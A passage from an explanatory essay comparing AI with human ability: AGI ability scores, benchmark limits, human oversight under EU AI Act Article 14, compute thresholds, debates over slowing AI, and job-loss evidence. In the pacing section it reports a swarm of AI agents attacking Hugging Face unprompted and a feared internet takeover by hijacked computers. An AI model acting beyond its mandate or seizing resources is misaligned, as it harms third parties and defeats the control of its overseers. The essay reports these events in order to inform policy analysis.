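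In both benchmarks, the model receives everything it needs at the start and submits the finished work at the end. Real clients change their minds, forget to mention things and answer questions. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to a client or working in a team, and warn that a model with a perfect score could still do worse than people at such projects. Brand and Burnham expect that even if models reached top scores on both benchmarks, people would have more planning, delegating and checking to do, as has already happened in programming.

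### Ten abilities and one average

Since no benchmark can include every task, another approach is to test the abilities that tasks depend on. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches a well-educated adult in both range of mental abilities and skill. The paper takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to go together in people. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, for a maximum score of 100.

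| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Machines get only 3 out of 10 for speed, partly because the tests go beyond reading, writing and arithmetic to include reacting to a signal, telling similar sights or sounds apart and moving a mouse pointer. Full marks for speed would raise GPT-5's total only to 64, so on this measure a machine can't become generally intelligent just by getting faster.

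A total score can hide the complete absence of an ability. If one system scores 9 on each of ten abilities and another scores 10 on nine of them but 0 on storing memories, both total 90. Yet the second system couldn't do a job that depends on remembering last week's decisions, however high its score in mathematics. The missing ability wouldn't matter for a single calculation.

Using the lowest score instead of the average would reveal the gap, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero despite GPT-5's large improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid both problems by publishing all ten scores, and they require a total of 100 for AGI, so a system that lacks any of the abilities can't qualify. GPT-5's 57% is misleading when people quote it alone or read it as the share of human work the model could do. The equal weights are meant to reward breadth and aren't based on what jobs require.

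Even a total score of 100 wouldn't prove that machines outperform people at every task, because the tests leave out physical skills and the specialist knowledge that many jobs need. Matching a well-educated adult is also easier than outperforming a surgeon at surgery. A machine with a low total can still outperform people at particular tasks.

### Scores that rise together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists describe as a general factor. If models have something similar, high scores on a few benchmarks would be evidence about how they would do on many untested tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on models having such a factor when it combines many benchmarks into one number.

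The results from Desai and colleagues support the idea. Models that ranked high on reasoning benchmarks usually ranked high on knowledge benchmarks too, often as consistently as on other reasoning benchmarks. (Summarisation was an exception.) They also tried to predict whether a model would get a particular question right, using a standard formula from educational testing:

$$p = \sigma(\theta - b).$$

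Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for time horizons. They compared predictions that gave each model one ability for two benchmarks with predictions that gave it a separate ability for each. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate abilities improved the predictions by only 0.011 on average for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The models' reasoning and knowledge scores therefore behaved almost like measures of a single ability.

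This could mean that models have a general ability, or that tests called "reasoning" also depend heavily on knowledge. It could also reflect differences in size, since larger models usually do better at almost everything, and the openly available models among the 53 ranged from half a billion weights to 685 billion. Similarly, among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet read better because they are usually older. Desai and colleagues got similar results when they analysed older and newer models separately, but each group could still contain both small and large models.

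A general factor is also little help in predicting how high a score will be. In the formula, a model with $\theta = 2$ has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question with $b = 0$ and a 2% chance with $b = 6$. If its successor has $\theta = 3$, the chances rise to 95% and 5%, so it still fails almost every question of the second type. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6 did better than GPT-5.2 on both the Remote Labor Index and an outside version of GDPval, but it completed only 4% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

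$b$ is unknown for a task that nobody has tried, and experience with people is a poor guide to it. Law exams don't test whether candidates can remember a client's name the next day, because nearly everyone who can pass can do that. GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics and 0 for storing memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person. It did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities in the table, so its scores did rise together, but its score for storing memories stayed at zero.

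Still, the general factor gives forecasters a reason to expect that a model which improves on many different tests will also improve on some tasks they don't cover. This expectation is strongest for tasks that resemble the tests, and much weaker for a task that requires an ability the models have hardly begun to show.

### What a high score is worth

Suppose a model beats a fair human baseline on a benchmark with sound marking and unpublished problems.

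This establishes that:

- with that harness and budget, the model did those tasks better than that group of people under the stated conditions;
- tasks of that difficulty and format are not beyond machines, whatever critics had predicted.

It makes it likelier that:

- the model will do well on new problems of the same kind;
- it will do better than lower-scoring models on many other tests;
- developers can turn it into a useful tool for the part of a job that the benchmark resembles.

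It leaves unknown:

- how the model copes when the instructions are incomplete or the client changes them halfway through;
- how often it makes rare but serious mistakes, since even 200 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of 1.5%;
- whether it has abilities that the benchmark didn't require, such as remembering next month what it learned today;
- whether it can do the whole job for less than a person would charge.

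## How the comparisons are used in policy debates

Governments have to write rules for AI while much about how machines compare with people is still unknown. These comparisons come up in debates about who should supervise AI systems, which models regulators should monitor, how fast companies should develop AI, and how many jobs will remain.

### Supervising systems that act faster than people

Some people doubt that humans can supervise machines that work far faster than they do. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz describes as millions of AI systems that work at machine speed while institutions lag behind.

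A person who tries to read everything a model writes can't keep up. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 75 words a second, while a person who reads 250 words a minute reads about 4. Reading all the output of one copy would take about 18 people, and a thousand copies would take about 18,000.

European Union law nevertheless relies on human supervisors. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The table lists what overseers must be able to do and how speed affects it.

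| What the overseer must be able to do | Whether machine speed gets in the way |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong | yes, if the person has to follow every step |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | indirectly, because more output leaves less time to check each item |
| Interpret the output correctly | only if there is too much of it |
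| Ignore, override or reverse the output | not if the system waits for the person's decision |
| Stop the system safely with a button or something similar | yes, if it can do the damage before the person reacts |

The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, a requirement that deliberately slows the process to human speed. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

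The duties in Article 14 start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Most Annex III decisions can wait for a person to check the machine's recommendation. A job applicant, for example, loses little if the check takes a day.

That person may not really check the machine's recommendations, which is a bigger problem than speed. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time and a clerk has to confirm 500 recommendations a day. A clerk who approves everything without looking will be right 495 times, so their work will look excellent even though they missed the five errors they were employed to catch. An employer could detect this by planting known errors. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded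 that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. Similarly, people at the software company that He and colleagues studied reviewed a shrinking share of its code while the amount of code grew.

People who defend computer networks often conclude that they should automate their response to attacks because machines act so quickly. In 2003, the Slammer worm spread by copying itself from computer to computer. The number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, a rate at which one becomes about 130 after a minute and 18,000 after two. A technician who took five minutes to decide would be far too late, so it makes sense to let software disconnect an infected computer without human approval.

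People who debate nuclear weapons usually treat the speed of machines as a reason to keep humans in control. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. An automatic response could have started a war. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Yet navies let automatic guns fire at incoming missiles because a sailor would be too slow.

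The right conclusion therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do compared with a delay. Wrongly disconnecting a laptop wastes an hour of someone's time, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Stock exchanges combine the two approaches. If American share prices fall by 7%, trading normally stops automatically for 15 minutes, which gives people time to think.

### Training computation as a stand-in for ability

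The AI Act also sets a threshold for identifying the general-purpose models that need the closest attention. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP in total. Lawmakers thus infer what a model can do from the amount of computation used to train it, much as Zheng and Meister infer from the growth of computing power that machines will excel.

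The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A company that develops a model with these capabilities must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The company can argue to the Commission that the model should be exempt from these requirements.

Engineers estimate the training total, $C$, from the number of weights, $N$, and the number of tokens the model trains on, $D$:

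$$C \approx 6ND.$$

During training, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about six operations per weight per token. A model with $10^{11}$ weights trained on $10^{13}$ tokens therefore needs about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just under the threshold. A model with ten times as many weights, trained on the same number of tokens, is well over it. Ten thousand H100 chips, each running at 40% of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, would reach the threshold in 29 days.

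Limiting the total number of operations used to train a model has practical advantages over setting a limit based on a test of its ability. A company can calculate the total before training starts, but can only get a benchmark score afterwards. It also can't change the total by training the model to score higher or lower on a test. Models trained with more operations have generally been more capable, and training them is so expensive that small firms rarely come near the limit. Total operations are also a better measure than operations per second, because slower chips can train the same model if they run for longer.

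The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Ho and colleagues (2024), in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14. EU negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023. If the trend continued for the next three years, a model that needed $10^{25}$ FLOP then would need only

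$$\frac{10^{25}}{2^{36/8}} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{23}$$

by December 2026, about 23 times less. At the ends of the range, the saving would be roughly 6-fold or 150-fold. An equally capable new model could therefore fall far below the threshold. The best models have meanwhile improved, so the threshold also catches models that are no longer among the most advanced. The Commission can change the number, and it can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of users.

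Training compute totals also leave out what happens after training. A different harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without any change to its weights. If Carlsmith's central estimate of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for the brain is right, a person's brain would take about 317 years to reach the threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. The threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first, but it provides very little information about how a model compares with a person.

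Amodei would prefer thresholds based on capability. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants a law to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. He proposes no specific levels and would leave them to a qualified agency, which would then have to deal with the faults of benchmarks.

### Whether to slow development down

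Participants in the debate about pace usually compare how fast AI improves with how fast people can learn to control it. Each side in the table also makes a claim about what AI will be able to do.

| Source | Claim about speed or ability | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | companies aim to build AI that far outperforms all people at essentially all cognitive tasks | a ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
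| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | automated research could improve AI faster than people can understand or control it | tools for slowing down later |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer | slower gains in capability, starting now |
| US administration, September 2026 | the United States leads China, and whoever wins at AI wins | no general slowdown |

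The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has 71,390 signatures, describes building machines that outperform people as a goal of companies. This claim is easier to support than a forecast that they will succeed. But the institute used a weaker definition when it announced the statement, under which superintelligence outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A ban based on that definition would take effect earlier, because it would cover machines that still fail at a large minority of tasks. The announcement also reports that leading experts expect superintelligence in less than ten years. Some do, but surveys of researchers give later median dates for less demanding milestones.

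*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies by one count, says more cautiously that these companies believe they "could be" close to automating AI research. It asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow development if that becomes necessary. In a comment beside the letter, Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, goes much further, saying that the companies are very close to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every metric of intelligence. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic supports the concern about acceleration in the letter, but it doesn't establish Zhao's claim because it covers well-defined tasks at one company.

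People inside the companies can see models that outsiders can't, so their worry deserves some weight. But thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count in which only about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the letter, ranging from 9.8% at Anthropic to 1.9% at Google DeepMind, though not signing doesn't mean disagreeing. The signatories also differ in their views. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to panic in a crisis.

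In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. The incident is good evidence that agents can pursue a goal in dangerous ways, but he gives no calculation to support the 6 to 12 month timeline.

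Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Whether it would depends on how quickly safety research would progress in that time, which neither METR's time horizons nor benchmark scores measure.

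In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. The AI Act fits the comparison well, because Article 14 will first apply four years after the agreement on the Act in December 2023. Over four years, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows more than 100-fold, and one that doubles every four months grows about 4,000-fold.

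President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports him saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and that critics were raising things that won't happen. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, adds that Trump and his allies consider the warnings overblown or self-serving. The suspicion of self-interest has some basis. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but points out that Amodei's company was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown might help it stay ahead. That possible conflict of interest is a reason to let someone else set the pace, but it doesn't affect whether AI is speeding up.

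Trump's argument also depends on AI becoming very powerful, since otherwise winning wouldn't matter so much. He and Amodei disagree mainly about whether falling behind China or losing control of AI is the greater danger. The comparisons between people and machines can't settle that, and they don't show that the first country to build a powerful system would keep its lead. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

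The administration had already delayed some models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its capabilities.

The two sides have since moved a little closer on checks, but not on speed. On 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). Companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord in September met officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027.

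In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei says that AI is "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". He still rejects a pause, but wants the law to limit how fast companies develop AI. For 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work. In *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), Parekh notes that Anthropic has itself adopted only a 14-day wait, though it has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

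The effect of a wait depends on how long a company takes to build a model. If a new model takes $g$ days and the company must then wait $w$ days before starting on the next, it can build $365/(g+w)$ models a year:

| Days to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 73 | 19 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

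A waiting period hardly affects slow development but strongly limits a runaway acceleration. Faster machines can't shorten the wait, so it limits the overall speedup, as the slow step does in Amdahl's law. The effect is smaller than the table shows, because staff and older models could keep working during the wait.

Critics consider Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's proposal for an AI slowdown too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI argues that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei's proposal also relies on outside evaluators having the same access as employees, but thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have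 not given them all of that access.

Opinion polls show support for slowing AI development, but they don't measure how fast AI is improving. IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) cites a September survey of 2,140 American adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly.

### From test results to job losses

Forecasts of job losses often begin with a list of tasks. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023) called a task "exposed" if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. It estimated that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half. The estimates cover tasks that could change and don't predict how many people would lose their jobs.

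Getting from tasks to jobs takes further assumptions. Suppose a share $e$ of working time goes on exposed tasks, machines cut that time by a fraction $r$, and customers then want $q$ times as much output. Employment changes by a factor of

$$q\,(1 - er).$$

If half of bookkeepers' time goes to tasks exposed to machines, and machines halve the time those tasks take, the same accounts need 25% less work. A quarter of the jobs would be lost if demand stayed the same, but none would be lost if cheaper accounts led customers to buy a third more. This calculation assumes that bookkeepers do everything the machine doesn't, and that employers turn all the saved time into fewer staff or more output.

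Longport reports that in early 2026 Amodei repeated one of the best-known forecasts, that AI could replace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. If demand did not grow, AI would have to cut the working time in those jobs by half. If 60% of that time goes to exposed tasks, AI would have to cut the time spent on them by 83%, far more than the 50% cut that qualifies a task as exposed.

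Machines can seem close to replacing workers or far from it, depending on the benchmark. Models matched or beat professionals in most of GDPval's comparisons, but the Center for AI Safety found that models could complete only a small share of freelance projects. Neither benchmark tests whether an employer could manage without an employee.

Employment records are better evidence, and they give some support to both sides. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records to show that, among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, even after adjusting for shocks that affected whole firms. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. However, the decline began in late 2022, when interest rates were rising and technology companies were cutting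 back after hiring heavily in the pandemic, so AI may not be the only cause.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. They found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents could do much. In Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the American workers most exposed to AI, but they did find some sign that firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations.

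These findings are compatible, because slower hiring would harm beginners long before it showed up as mass unemployment. They support concern about young workers in a few occupations. They don't show anything close to the loss of half of entry-level jobs in Amodei's forecast, though that forecast runs until early 2031. The gap that Demirer and colleagues found between code written and software released also suggests that employers still need people for the steps machines don't do.

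### Acting before the evidence is firm

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, is meant to give governments a shared account of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and over 100 experts contributed. It calls AI's abilities "jagged" because a system can solve very hard problems and still fail at some that look easy. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release don't reliably predict how a system will behave in use. The report says progress through 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate sharply.

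This wording is fair to the evidence, and it stops a minister from treating one benchmark score as a forecast. But it doesn't help the minister much in choosing a policy, since someone who wants to wait can cite the first possibility and someone who wants a ban can cite the last. It was also published before the Hugging Face attack and METR's findings on Anthropic, which make acceleration harder to dismiss.

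Governments can act early or wait for proof, a choice the experts call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may adopt rules that don't work and are hard to remove. If they wait, a disaster may happen before they have proof. Acting early can make sense even if the disaster is unlikely. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk of an attack that would do $200 billion of damage. The rule pays for itself if the yearly chance of such an attack without it is above 1%. This argument requires evidence that the rule would halve the risk, but it doesn't require showing that machines will outperform people at everything.

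Some rules would do much more harm than others if they turned out to be mistaken. A permanent ban would give up whatever medicines and other benefits the banned systems could have produced, and a badly chosen threshold could burden companies for years while dangerous models stay below it. Incident reports and outside audits do much less harm if the danger turns out to be small, and they also produce evidence that governments lack. A 60-day wait falls in between, because a government could lift it within a day but companies couldn't get the lost months back.
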